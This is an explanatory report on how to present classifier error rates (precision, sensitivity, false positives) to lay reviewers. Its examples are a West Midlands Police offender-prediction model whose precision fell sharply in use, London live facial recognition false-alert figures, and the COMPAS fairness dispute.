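Shen and colleagues' experiment recruited American online workers and covered one subject and only static displays. But it was large and randomised, and replacing the technical terms takes a developer almost no effort.

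### Bars, curves and tables

In *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman (2019) tested Classee, a bar chart they designed, against confusion matrices and ROC curves. Classee shows counts as two bars that cross a horizontal line. For the hospital's tool, one bar would show the ill patients, with the 90 flagged above the line and the 10 missed below it. The other would show the healthy patients, with the 495 flagged by mistake above the line and the other 9,405 below it. Everyone above the line was flagged, so a reader can judge precision by comparing the parts of the two bars above it.

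Of the 18 participants, six worked in machine learning, six worked with mathematics but not machine learning, and six did neither. Within each group, two people used each type of display. Participants completed six tasks about classifiers with two outcomes and nine about classifiers with more than two, and said how confident they were in each answer.

On the tasks with two outcomes, participants with a background in machine learning or mathematics made almost no mistakes with any display. The others made more mistakes, and those using tables were too confident in their wrong answers. Those using bar charts or ROC curves were less sure when they were wrong, which might prompt a reviewer to ask for help.

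Participants gave more wrong answers when they had to apply the figures to a practical purpose. Three tasks asked which threshold gave the most false positives, the most false negatives or the fewest errors overall. Three more used the same data but asked for the best threshold for checking people's identity, detecting cancer or sorting pictures. The reasoning was the same, because the instructions said which errors to limit, but participants struggled to connect terms such as "false positive" with real things such as an intruder.

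Interviews during the tasks showed why. Twelve of the 18 participants had difficulty with the four basic terms, including some who worked in machine learning, and ten confused the direction of errors. All but one of those using tables mixed up false positives and false negatives. Users of the ROC curve had to keep rereading the formulas, and the curve did not show the group sizes. One participant who implemented classifiers for a living could not remember how to calculate accuracy, despite saying that it was all clients asked for.

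Another participant, who hated graphs, answered all six of the two-outcome tasks correctly and with high confidence, then gave the bar chart nearly the lowest possible ratings. As in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, how much someone liked a display did not show how well they understood it.

The study had two people per condition, so it cannot show which display is best, and Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues say its results do not generalise. They also designed one of the three displays being compared, and they concede that the colours in the two-outcome table were poorly chosen. Shen and colleagues found no clear overall advantage for bars over a table when both used plain words. In Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues' study, the bar chart may have done better partly because the tables kept the technical terms, which are easier to understand with bars.

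The bar chart would also work poorly for the hospital. If the block of 9,405 healthy patients were 20 centimetres long, the block of 10 missed patients would be only 0.2 millimetres long. When the target is rare, a developer would need to enlarge the small blocks in a separate chart or write the numbers beside them.

### When a chart changes opinions

A new display can also change what people approve without making them better informed. Van Berkel and colleagues asked 80 people recruited online whether an algorithm for predicting reoffending or loan repayment should use particular facts about a person. Some saw a written summary of the data, and others saw a scatterplot, which shows each person as a dot. Those who saw the scatterplot were less likely to approve the use of a fact.

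The question was about fairness, so nobody can say which group was right. But a developer who chooses the format has some influence over the answer, perhaps without knowing it. Technical knowledge does not fully protect readers either. Van Berkel and colleagues describe a study by Kaur and colleagues in which machine learning practitioners were excited by visualisations of a model and took them at face value, when they should have used them to look for problems. A committee could ask for important results in two formats and see whether its members react differently.

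### A police forecast with a verbal scale

Another problem is how to show everyday users that a number is uncertain. The West Midlands Police Data Analytics Lab's *Crime Seasonality Planner* (2022) describes a dashboard that forecasts the number of crimes of each type for the next 12 months. Managers use it to plan staffing, restrict annual leave and time crime-prevention campaigns. The lab reports the mean absolute percentage error, the average gap between forecast and recorded crime as a percentage of recorded crime, and says it chose this measure because it is easy to interpret. Sensitivity and precision do not apply because the dashboard is not a classifier.

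The dashboard shows the error next to each forecast. The error was 4.9% for personal robbery, 6.3% for residential burglary, 22.9% for serious violence and 35.8% for rapes of women and girls. In a month with 100 recorded residential burglaries, the forecast would typically be off by about six. According to Oswald and colleagues, the dashboard also places the error on a "probability yardstick", a scale that expresses degrees of likelihood in words. They suggest that this could reduce over-reliance on the forecasts, and note that it fits an earlier proposal to grade the output of police AI the way officers grade intelligence.

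The lab watched experienced analysts use the dashboard and rewrote its welcome page and pop-up notes in response to their questions. It made more changes after a briefing for senior leaders. Most classifier developers seem to give readers less attention than this, but watching people use a display does not measure whether they understand it. Oswald and colleagues base their hope about over-reliance on research into other systems.

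Describing this error with words for probability also carries some risk. An average error of 10% measures how far the forecasts tend to miss, not the chance that a forecast is right. A manager who sees it described as "likely" could easily confuse the two.

The figure probably makes the forecasts look a little more accurate than they are, because the lab tried several forecasting methods for each crime, kept the one with the smallest error on the test data, and reports that same error on the dashboard. For some crimes, a new recording system had distorted the latest test year, so the lab displayed the error from the year before.

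A forecast with a small error can still describe crime incorrectly. When victims report a rape long afterwards and do not know the exact date, the records often give 1 January or the first of a month. The planner can therefore learn to expect a January peak that exists only in the records. The lab added a box explaining this for such crimes, which helps the reader more here than any scale of error could.

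The ethics committee did not discuss the planner much. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 06.07.22* (2022) show that the agenda allowed five minutes for presenting it and two staffing tools together. The minutes record no questions about its errors, and the committee advised approval. In December 2025, West Midlands Police still listed the planner among its tools, with forecasts for 26 types of crime.

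### Training reviewers or adding a statistician

Training reviewers with a short explanation, instead of changing the display, does not seem to be enough. Everyone in the study by Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues received a tutorial on the four basic terms and could reopen it at any time, yet two-thirds had trouble with the terms. One participant expected to forget them completely within 30 minutes. Even trained reviewers would need the definitions printed beside the figures.

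Longer education has mixed results. The trainee mathematics teachers in Weber and colleagues' study solved only 36% of the problems given in counts, and their schooling may have taught them the habit that hindered them. This suggests training should have people practise drawing up a table of counts rather than memorise formulas.

Training can also change opinions. Van Berkel and colleagues report that Pierson surveyed university students before and after an hour of teaching and discussion on algorithmic fairness, and that the computer science students changed their views. This does not show that they had learned to read a tool's scores, so an organisation that trains its reviewers should test them on a confusion matrix they have not seen before.

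Somewhat different evidence supports adding a statistician. In Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues' study, participants who worked with mathematics or machine learning made almost no mistakes on the two-outcome tasks, even with the displays that confused everyone else. The numbers are tiny, but the reader's background seems to have mattered more than the type of chart. A statistician can also notice when a developer has left out information, such as the base rate, that redesigning the published figures can't supply.

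For example, at the same West Midlands meeting in July 2022, a committee member noticed that some of the sums did not add up in the force's analysis, which put the benefits of its drone unit at 7.34 times the costs. The member recommended rechecking every calculation. Better charts would have made the total easier to read but would not have corrected it. The committee also offered to have a group of its expert members examine a planned trial of police patrols in more detail.

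Specialists can make it harder for other members to speak. Oswald and colleagues cite research on medical ethics committees in which community members felt outnumbered by experts and lost influence. The paper suggests that specialists act as intermediaries who explain technical material to lay members and take their concerns back to the developers. A statistician can tell the committee that 495 of 585 flags are wrong, but has no special authority to decide whether that is acceptable.

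No experiment described here directly compares redesigning the presentation, training reviewers and providing expert help. Plain words and counts are the cheapest option, and Shen and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence for plain words than exists for training or expert help. Plain words and counts also make a statistician's explanation easier to follow, so a committee that can afford an expert still has reason to ask for them.

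## A police ethics committee and a model of future offending

The committee that advises West Midlands Police publishes most of its minutes and briefing papers, so outsiders can follow one classifier over five years. The classifier predicted which known offenders would cause serious harm. When its developers compared its output with later events, they found most of its flags were wrong, and they reported this to the committee in writing. The minutes do not show that anyone on the committee raised this finding.

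### A forecast for offender managers

Offender managers are police officers who supervise people with a criminal record and try to keep them from offending again. In April 2019, data scientists in the force's Data Analytics Lab proposed a tool to help these officers choose whom to work with. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Notes of meeting held Wednesday 03 April 2019* (2019), the tool was meant to direct help, such as job training, mental health support and addiction treatment, not to lead to punishment.

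The tool had two parts. The first was a harm score, which ranks people by how recent, frequent and severe their past offences are, with additions for drug use and intelligence reports. It does not predict future offending. The second was a classifier called the Integrated Offender Management model. *Independent Report on the West Midlands Police RFSDi Harm Score* (Babuta, 2022) explains that this model estimated the probability that a person in the low or medium harm groups would move into the high or "super high" group. The forecast covered the next two years, and the lab used a probability of 0.6 as the cut-off for a flag.

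Most of the model's inputs described a person's criminal history, such as the number of crimes in a given period and the number of times in custody. Others measured how central the person was in networks of offenders, according to West Midlands Police's *IOM Model Answers* (2019).

In its data protection assessment, West Midlands Police said the lab had built the model to maximise specificity rather than sensitivity, in order to minimise false positives.

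### Approval at the third attempt

The Police and Crime Commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, set up the committee in 2019. Oswald and colleagues describe it as a group of volunteers that meets every three months and has no budget or powers of its own. The chief constable decides whether to use a tool. Under the committee's terms of reference, its members should include data science specialists, a human rights expert and residents of the West Midlands, and the principles it applies should include accuracy and rigour.

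The April 2019 meeting was the committee's first. Members praised the lab's focus on not wrongly identifying people as likely to become serious offenders, but they did not approve the model. They wanted to know how the lab would measure the model's accuracy, what would happen to people the model flagged, and whether any of its inputs could stand in for ethnicity. They also worried about the model's use of stop-and-search records in which officers had found nothing illegal. They asked for more readable papers, suggested that members might need training in data science, and voted unanimously to request more information.

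The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Notes of meeting held Wednesday 24 July 2019* (2019) show members asking good questions about the scores. One asked whether the lab had tried different cut-offs. The lab's principal data scientist replied that it had compared them for stability and that experience would help to show which was appropriate. Another asked how the lab had tested the model's accuracy, and the data scientist referred members to the results in the first paper. A chief inspector said the force managed about 6,000 offenders, while the data produced roughly 48,000, far more than it could manage.

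The committee told the lab that evidence of the model's predictive value was "absolutely essential". It asked for a fuller explanation of the accuracy tests and a non-technical summary of the results after a planned rebuild, and again voted for more information. The lab promised to keep checking that the model did not lose accuracy over time.

In January 2020 the committee advised approval with major amendments, according to West Midlands Police's *Update for RFSDi Harm Score* (2024). Oswald and colleagues report that the committee's concerns also led the lab to remove the records of stop-and-searches that found nothing. Officers in Dudley and Birmingham West began trialling the tool in October 2021, and the committee recommended an evaluation of the trial. Without that recommendation, the scores from real use might never have become public.

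### Four sets of scores

West Midlands Police's *Internal Evaluation of the RFSDi Harm Score and the Integrated Offender Management* (2022), which a member of the lab wrote, gives four sets of scores for the model.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.997 | 0.96 |
| In use, everyone classed as high harm | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
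| In use, people newly becoming high harm | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.005 |
| Early results after a rebuild | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The second row gives averages for the eight months from late September 2021 to April 2022. It compares the model's flags with everyone classed as high harm, which the lab describes as essentially what it built the model to predict. The third row covers a single run from early October 2021 and compares its flags with the people who became high harm in the following two months.

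Comparing the first two rows, the lab wrote that most of the measures "remain similar" but that precision had "fallen considerably". It did not explain why precision alone would fall. The underlying counts show that specificity had also changed, which explains the fall in precision.

The evaluation does not give those counts, but the scores are enough to estimate them. Rearranging the formula for precision gives the base rate:

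base rate = (precision × false positive rate) / (precision × false positive rate + sensitivity × (1 − precision))

For the second row, this is (0.38 × 0.07) / (0.38 × 0.07 + 0.75 × 0.62), or 5.4%. The same calculation for the original test gives about 9%. The next table applies these base rates to 1,000 people.

| | Original test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| High harm, flagged | 66 | 41 |
| High harm, missed | 24 | 13 |
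| Not high harm, flagged | 3 | 66 |
| Not high harm, not flagged | 907 | 880 |

False alarms rose from 3 per 1,000 people to 66. The two specificities look similar, but raising the false positive rate from 0.3% to 7% produces 23 times as many false alarms for a group of the same size.

The fall in specificity explains most of the fall in precision. The base rate was also lower in use than in the test, but a lower base rate reduces precision only slightly when there are hardly any false positives. If specificity had stayed at 0.997, precision in use would have been about 93%. If only specificity had changed from the test, precision would have been about 51%. The lab had built the model to keep false positives rare, and the committee had praised it for that, but the model did not keep them rare in use.

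A reviewer could have spotted the problem in two other ways, without reconstructing the table. A rule that flags nobody would have classified 94.6% of these people correctly, compared with 92% for the model, so most of the model's flags had to be wrong. The reviewer could also have checked the cut-off. If the model's probabilities had been well calibrated, at least 60% of the people with a probability of 0.6 or more would have been high harm. Only 38% were, so the probabilities for flagged people were much too high.

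The reconstruction is approximate because the lab rounded its scores and averaged them over several months. Rounding alone means the base rate in use could have been from about 5% to 6%. A later count suggests the rate may since have been lower. In reply to a freedom of information request, West Midlands Police reported that in July 2023 it had scores for 357,561 people, of whom 7,451 (2.1%) were in the two highest harm groups. With that base rate and the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would be only 19%. The rate may be lower because the lab defined high harm differently in its evaluation, or because the number of people in those groups changed.

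The lab noticed a large jump in the number of people classed as high harm in January 2022. It could not fully explain the jump but pointed to changes in the system that supplied the data. The jump cannot account for all the false alarms, because the October 2021 run had already flagged about 11% of people, compared with 7% in the original test.

### One correct flag in 200

The lab wrote that it was mainly interested in how well the model identified people who *become* high harm. For that task, precision was 0.005, so only one flag in 200 was correct.

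Only 345 people became high harm in the period the lab examined. With a sensitivity of 0.56, the model flagged about 193 of them. For these to be 0.5% of all flags, it must have flagged roughly 39,000 people. This fits the force's database of 350,000 people, 11% of which is 38,500.

The lab rightly warned that this precision was hard to interpret. The model forecast what people would do over two years, but the lab had compared its flags with only two months of events. A person flagged in October 2021 who became high harm in early 2023 would count as a false alarm, even though the forecast was correct.

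If people had continued to become high harm at the same rate, about 4,100 would have done so over two years. If the model had again flagged 56% of them, about 2,300 of its 39,000 flags would have been right, which gives a rough estimate of 6%. The lab may also have counted flags for people who were already high harm as errors, since they could not newly become so. In the eight-month figures, 41 of every 107 flags were for such people. Leaving them out would raise the estimate to about 10%.

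The short window therefore accounts for much of the gap between 0.5% and an acceptable figure, but not all of it. Even after two years, about nine in ten flags would probably have been wrong.

This also casts doubt on the high scores from the original test. If the lab's description of its target is accurate, a precision of 0.96 means the model was good at recognising people who belonged in the high harm group, some of whom may already have had long records of serious offences. Forecasting who will join the group is harder, and the committee had been discussing the model as a forecast.

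### Scores that do not fit together

By the time of the evaluation, the lab was rebuilding the model, and it described the new version's early results as closer to the original ones. The new version's precision was 0.98, higher than in the first test. But its four scores cannot all have been calculated from the same group of people.

A sensitivity of 0.82, a specificity of 0.98 and a precision of 0.98 imply that about 54% of the people in the test were high harm. Accuracy would then be 89%, not the reported 95%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, an accuracy of 95% implies that about 19% were high harm, and precision would then be 90%, not 98%.

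Rounding alone can't explain the mismatch. Even if sensitivity were 0.825, specificity 0.985 and precision 0.975, which give the highest accuracy that rounding allows, accuracy would be only 92%. The lab might have misprinted one of the scores, averaged them over different runs or calculated them on different data. A base rate near 54% would suggest that some of the scores came from a test set in which the lab had deliberately included many high harm people.

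If the new sensitivity and specificity are correct, the rebuilt model would be an improvement. At the earlier base rate of 5.4%, it would correctly flag 44 people in every 1,000 and wrongly flag 19. Its precision would be about 70%, which is much better than 38% but far from 98%. Its false positive rate of 2% would still be nearly seven times that of the original test. A committee that had the four counts could have worked all this out without algebra.

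### What the committee discussed

The committee received the lab's evaluation in November 2022. Its executive summary mentioned an update on the model's performance but gave no scores, and none of its recommendations dealt with the fall in precision. The figures were in the sixth section, where the lab said openly that precision had fallen "precipitously" for people newly becoming high harm. The lab did not convert the figures into numbers of people wrongly flagged.

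According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 09.11.22* (2023), the discussion centred on the request to add suspects to the harm score, and several members were uneasy about treating suspects like offenders. One member did raise the concern that possible weaknesses in the harm score could affect the quality of the predictions. The presenter answered that these concerns were mainly about the missing suspect data.

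Neither precision nor the rise in false positives appears in the minutes. The committee praised the lab for its openness to independent evaluation, noted that the lab had accepted recommendations about the risks of the predictive part, and then asked for more information about suspects.

Minutes are summaries, so a member may have asked about precision without the secretary recording it. But the committee's later requests do not mention it either. In February 2023 the committee asked for a case study on suspect data and a report on progress with Babuta's recommendations. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee minutes and advice 10.05.23* (2023) show that the committee postponed both items to a later meeting.

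The committee also had an independent report by Babuta, who had interviewed and surveyed the officers who tried the tool but had not assessed its technical performance. For that, the report referred readers to the papers the lab had given the committee in 2019 and 2020, before the trial began. The model's developers were therefore the only people known to have checked its scores in use.

Babuta's findings could still have prompted questions. Constables and sergeants complained that the tool put too many people in the high harm groups, leaving them with an unmanageable list, and missed others who belonged there. None of them found either part of the tool useful, though inspectors were much more positive. The complaints were mostly about the harm score, so they do not confirm that the classifier raised too many false alarms. The lab replied that over-classification had not come up in its own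 interviews. But it had interviewed only five officers, none of them constables, and the same document showed that 62% of the model's flags were wrong.

These errors probably affected few people. Only 15 officers had access to the dashboard, they kept to their usual procedures during the trial, and most made little use of the predictions. However, some inspectors passed names from the predictive list to neighbourhood teams for preventive work. One screenshot shows 361 people under 25 in the Aston area of Birmingham, 27 of whom the model flagged as more likely to become high harm. If 38% of flags were correct, about ten of these 27 would be. An officer could not have told from the screen which flags were correct, or that about 17 were wrong.

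Babuta found too little evidence to support wider use and recommended a controlled study of the predictive model. The lab, in its own evaluation, recommended improving the dashboard and making it available to offender managers across the force.

### The study of the committee

Oswald and colleagues interviewed 26 people for their 2024 study: ten committee members, six people from the lab and the police, and ten community representatives. They also read the minutes and examined the model's dashboard. They found no record that the committee had commented on the fall in precision, either in November 2022 or later. They suggested that this might be because it is hard to judge what a change in such scores means.

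Their own account supports this suggestion. They describe accuracy, sensitivity and specificity as "largely unchanged" between the test and real use, as the lab did. The team included computer scientists and defined all four scores correctly in its glossary. If it could overlook a 23-fold rise in the false positive rate, lay members reading the same table before a three-hour meeting had little chance of spotting it. The study's suggestion for how the model might still be used also depends on the model having high specificity.

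Committee members told the researchers they had struggled with technical papers. One recalled that in 2019 and 2020 the lab had tried to explain its data science to members without a statistical background, who were grateful but still did not understand. The committee then recruited more statisticians and data scientists. The same member said of this change, "I don't need to understand some of the technical stuff anymore." Another said members had sometimes asked the lab to simplify its papers.

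Oswald and colleagues warn that relying on specialists can discourage other members from learning. The events of November 2022 also suggest a risk that members without technical training will assume a specialist would have spoken up if a score were alarming. The minutes do not show whether anyone reasoned this way, or how closely the specialists read the table.

The committee did react strongly to a poor score in another project it advised, the Home Office's National Data Analytics Solution. The project was developing a model to predict serious violence with guns or knives. A representative of the lab or police recalled offering a "fifty four percent prediction" that a named person would commit such an offence within two years. Committee members repeatedly replied that this was not good enough. The developers later found an error in their code, and the true figure was much lower. They shelved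 the project, partly because of the committee's objections.

The offender model's precision in use was 38%, lower than the 54% that members had rejected. Members saw the 38% in the last line of a small table, under three scores that looked excellent. The contrast suggests that members can judge a score when they hear it as the chance that the police are right about a particular person, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing and an interviewee's memory is weaker evidence than minutes.

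Another weakness was that the committee had no fixed procedure for checking tools after approving them. One member wanted yearly updates on each model's performance, but said that updates came only ad hoc. Someone from the lab or police confirmed that there was no specific requirement to bring a project back. Oswald and colleagues recommend clear triggers for returning a tool to the committee, extra time for technical discussion, and continuing help for members to understand the four scores. They also want the lab to explain why it favours one score over another.

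Marion Oswald, who led the study, has chaired the committee since it began, and a second researcher was also a member. To try to limit bias, the team had people with no direct link to the committee choose the participants from the committee and the lab and analyse their interviews. Readers should still be somewhat cautious about the study's favourable conclusions, for example that the committee provides meaningful scrutiny. The finding about precision is more secure, because it reflects poorly on the committee and anyone can check it against the published minutes.

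### What became of the model

In July 2023 West Midlands Police said the model was not in use, pending further information for the committee. In June 2024 the lab returned with a proposal to add suspects to the harm score. The lab's paper said that the proposal did not concern the predictive model and that a new dashboard would not include it.

This is hard to reconcile with the account by Oswald and colleagues, who write that the rebuild discussed in June 2024, which added suspect data, was meant to address the model's low precision. The precision figures were for the predictive model, which the lab said still used only data on charged offenders, so adding suspects to the harm score could not have improved them. Oswald and colleagues note elsewhere that the suspect data was for the harm score. They seem to have confused the 2022 rebuild of the classifier with the 2024 revision of the harm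 score, an easy mistake because the two shared a name and a dashboard.

The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024) show that the lab supported its new proposal with case studies of two people whose harm scores would have been higher with suspect data, which might have led officers to step in earlier. A committee member asked how often this would happen. The presenter said it was difficult to say, because examining each case took so much work. Two such cases cannot show how many people would receive a high score and never go on to offend, so the committee again lacked the figure it needed to judge false alarms.

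In December 2025, West Midlands Police listed four predictive machine learning models in use: forecasts of knife crime and of vehicle theft by area, the crime planner, and a model concerning stalking and harassment. The offender model was not among them. The force has not said that it dropped the model because of its precision.

The committee has since become the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. According to its *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*, much of the panel's recent work has involved reviewing tools that do not forecast anyone's behaviour, including a chatbot for non-emergency calls, software that merges duplicate records of the same offender, and a system that searches video evidence for objects. The panel's concerns led the force to tell callers they were talking to a machine and to let them reach a person instead.

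The stalking model raises the same problems as the offender model. It estimates the probability that someone who has stalked or harassed others will commit a high harm crime, and a similar model estimates the risk to victims. The panel worried that the model could produce many false negatives and false positives, and asked the lab to bring the project back after further development. By December 2025 the force was using it. The annual report gives no scores for the model, and neither the report nor the force's list mentions a second review.

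## How the choice of score decides who bears the errors

The West Midlands lab built its offender model for high specificity, choosing to risk missing some people rather than flagging others wrongly. The score a developer tries to maximise determines the threshold, which determines how many errors are false alarms and how many are misses. Who those errors hurt depends on what happens to the people the tool flags.

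For example, moving the hospital's tool to the higher threshold improves its accuracy and spares 297 healthy patients a false alarm, but it misses 20 more patients who are ill. If a flag leads to a blood test, the change saves each of those healthy patients a few minutes, while the 20 ill patients may go untreated. If a flag leads straight to a dangerous operation, the higher threshold could do less harm overall.

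### Workload and alarm fatigue

False alarms can also harm patients the tool flagged correctly, because checking them takes up staff time. At the original threshold, the hospital's tool flags 585 patients, 90 of them ill. Suppose the staff can check no more than 585. At the lower threshold, the tool flags 1,582 patients, 97 of them ill. If the staff check these in no particular order, they get through 37% of them and find about 36 ill patients. The tool's sensitivity rises from 90% to 97%, but the hospital finds fewer than half as many ill patients.

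The staff could avoid this by checking the patients with the highest numbers first, but they would then be checking the same 585 people as before.

Staff who hear many false alarms may also start to respond slowly to alarms or ignore them, which is known as alarm fatigue. A correct flag counts towards sensitivity whether or not anyone acts on it. If nurses ignored half of all alarms at random, a tool with 90% sensitivity would bring help to only 45% of ill patients.

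### Live facial recognition in London

Live facial recognition cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The software gives each comparison a similarity score between 0 and 1 and alerts officers if the score reaches a threshold. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, usually sets the threshold at 0.64. Its watchlists in 2026 typically held 17,000 to 19,000 people.

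Reports commonly give false alerts either as a share of faces scanned or as a share of all alerts. The first figure is almost exactly the false positive rate, because hardly anyone who walks past is on the watchlist.

The latest official figures are in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which covers 6 January to 16 October. Its rows add up to 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 17 false alerts. The table compares these figures with earlier ones and with a trial that British Transport Police, a separate force, ran at London railway stations.

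| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, one day in February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 0.081% | 87.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, January to October 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| Railway stations, up to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

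The Metropolitan Police prefer the rate per face. In *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the force described its rate of 0.0003% as "exceptionally low". The "False Alert Rate" in the 2026 record is also calculated per face. On 9 January in Croydon, one of nine alerts (11%) was false, but the rate is listed as 0.01%. The force sometimes gets its own measure wrong. One false alert among 12,308 faces in Uxbridge is 0.008%, but the record lists 0.00008%, apparently because someone added a percent sign to a fraction without converting it.

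The campaign group Big Brother Watch prefers the rate per alert. It calculated that 150 of the force's 175 alerts up to May 2023 were false, or about six in seven, while the force was quoting a false alert rate of 0.017%. Both figures were correct, but 95 of the 150 false alerts came from the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival. In the group's own list of deployments, only three of the 19 alerts from January 2022 onwards were false.

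A reviewer who saw only the rate per face for Oxford Circus in 2020 would probably have approved a system whose alerts were wrong seven times out of eight. The campaigners' 2023 total, on its own, would probably have led a reviewer to reject a much improved system. The Metropolitan Police now do well on both measures. Their 2026 record counts about 50 unconfirmed alerts as true, and a few of its rows do not add up, but even if all the doubtful alerts were false, fewer than 3% of alerts would have been wrong.

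The rate of false alerts per face is still a poor measure of whether a deployment achieved anything. *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (2026), a Metropolitan Police announcement, cites a Croydon pilot with 173 arrests and one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that British Transport Police also had one false match, among more than 500,000 faces, but made no arrests directly from the technology. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that when the rail trial had covered 330,000 faces, its only alert was the false one. A reviewer who looked only at false alerts per face would have approved both projects, and would also have approved a system that never raised an alert.

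In August, British Transport Police extended the trial to November and added Underground stations, describing it as a way to assess how the technology performs on the railway (*BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*).

A target set as a percentage of faces scanned can permit many false alerts when the number of faces is large. The Home Office aimed for a false alert rate of 0.1% in a trial at the port of Holyhead in November 2025. According to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*, the cameras scanned about 7,500 faces, which led to two interventions and no false alerts. The target would have allowed seven or eight false alerts. For the 4.65 million faces scanned in London, it would have allowed about 4,650, more than all the alerts, true and false, that officers received there.

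Critics of the police sometimes divide by the number of faces scanned too. Computer Weekly quotes Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, who pointed out that the 2024 deployments scanned nearly two million faces and led to 804 arrests, a rate of 0.04%. Mistakes and arrests both look rare as a share of everyone who walked past. But Garbett's figure does show how many people the police scan for each arrest, which matters to anyone who objects to the scanning itself.

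In 2025, Big Brother Watch also pointed out that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 led to 962 arrests, or 46%. In the 2026 record, the share is about 52%. An alert can be correct without leading to an arrest, because the watchlists include registered sex offenders whom officers stop only to check that they are obeying court orders.

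Passers-by who resemble someone on the list bear the false alerts. Of the ten people falsely flagged in 2024–25, officers did not stop four and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Earlier, officers had held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match, according to South West Londoner. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the force called the imbalance "not statistically significant" and the sample very small. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time, and if 30% were, about 0.2% of the time.

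The force's main reply to its critics is that officers review every alert before acting and that no false alert has led to an arrest. It repeated this in April 2026 after a court ruled that its policy was lawful (*Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*). This answers fears of wrongful arrest well, but the force's record doesn't include wanted people who walked past unnoticed. Raising the threshold protects innocent passers-by but lets more wanted people through, and their future victims are harmed by those misses. Nobody can count the misses on an ordinary street, so testers have to add volunteers' photographs to a watchlist and send the volunteers past the cameras.

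### The COMPAS dispute

Errors can also fall unevenly on different groups. In 2016, ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, examined COMPAS, the tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It compared the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. About 60% of those labelled higher risk were arrested again, whether they were Black or white. But among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk.

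Downey, in *Algorithmic Fairness*, calculates the rates for each group from the confusion matrices. The table converts them into counts per 1,000 defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, labelled higher risk | 370 | 206 |
| Rearrested, labelled lower risk | 144 | 188 |
| Not rearrested, labelled higher risk | 218 | 142 |
| Not rearrested, labelled lower risk | 268 | 464 |
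| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Northpointe (now equivant), the company behind COMPAS, replied that its test was unbiased because it predicted equally well for Black and white defendants. Its *Response to ProPublica* says that statistical and technical errors "led to a false conclusion of racial bias". The company also objected that ProPublica had counted medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* cites the company's own user guide, which says supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the gap widened. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be labelled high risk.

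Each side had chosen a different definition of fairness. Northpointe wanted a label to be equally reliable for both groups, which means equal precision. ProPublica wanted people who would not reoffend to run the same risk of a wrong label, which means equal false positive rates. When the groups have different base rates, an imperfect tool cannot in general satisfy both. This follows from the definitions of the scores:

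false positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision) / precision × base rate / (1 − base rate)

If two groups have the same sensitivity and precision but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, because the false positive rate also depends on the base rate. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 500 people in A will reoffend but 200 in B.

| | True positives | False positives | Sensitivity | Precision | False positive rate |
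|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 200 | 60% | 60% | 200 / 500 = 40% |
| Group B, with A's precision | 120 | 80 | 60% | 60% | 80 / 800 = 10% |
| Group B, with A's false positive rate | 120 | 320 | 60% | 27% | 320 / 800 = 40% |

If precision is equal, people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to get a wrong label in group A as in group B. If the false positive rates are equal, a label is right 60% of the time in group A and 27% of the time in group B. A developer could make both measures equal by letting sensitivity differ. For instance, flagging only 125 people in group A, 75 of them correctly, would give the same 60% precision and 10% false positive rate as in group B. But the tool would then miss 85% of the reoffenders in group A and 40% of those in group B. All three measures can be equal only if the tool makes no mistakes or the groups have the same base rate.

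A critique of ProPublica in the AI Incident Database argues that a group with a higher rate of reoffending will "mechanically" have a higher false positive rate, even if the scores are unbiased. This is a good objection to treating the gap as proof that the tool is biased, but a false positive still harms a defendant who would not have reoffended, even if the gap follows from the arithmetic. Reoffending is also measured by arrests, so part of the difference between the groups may reflect policing.

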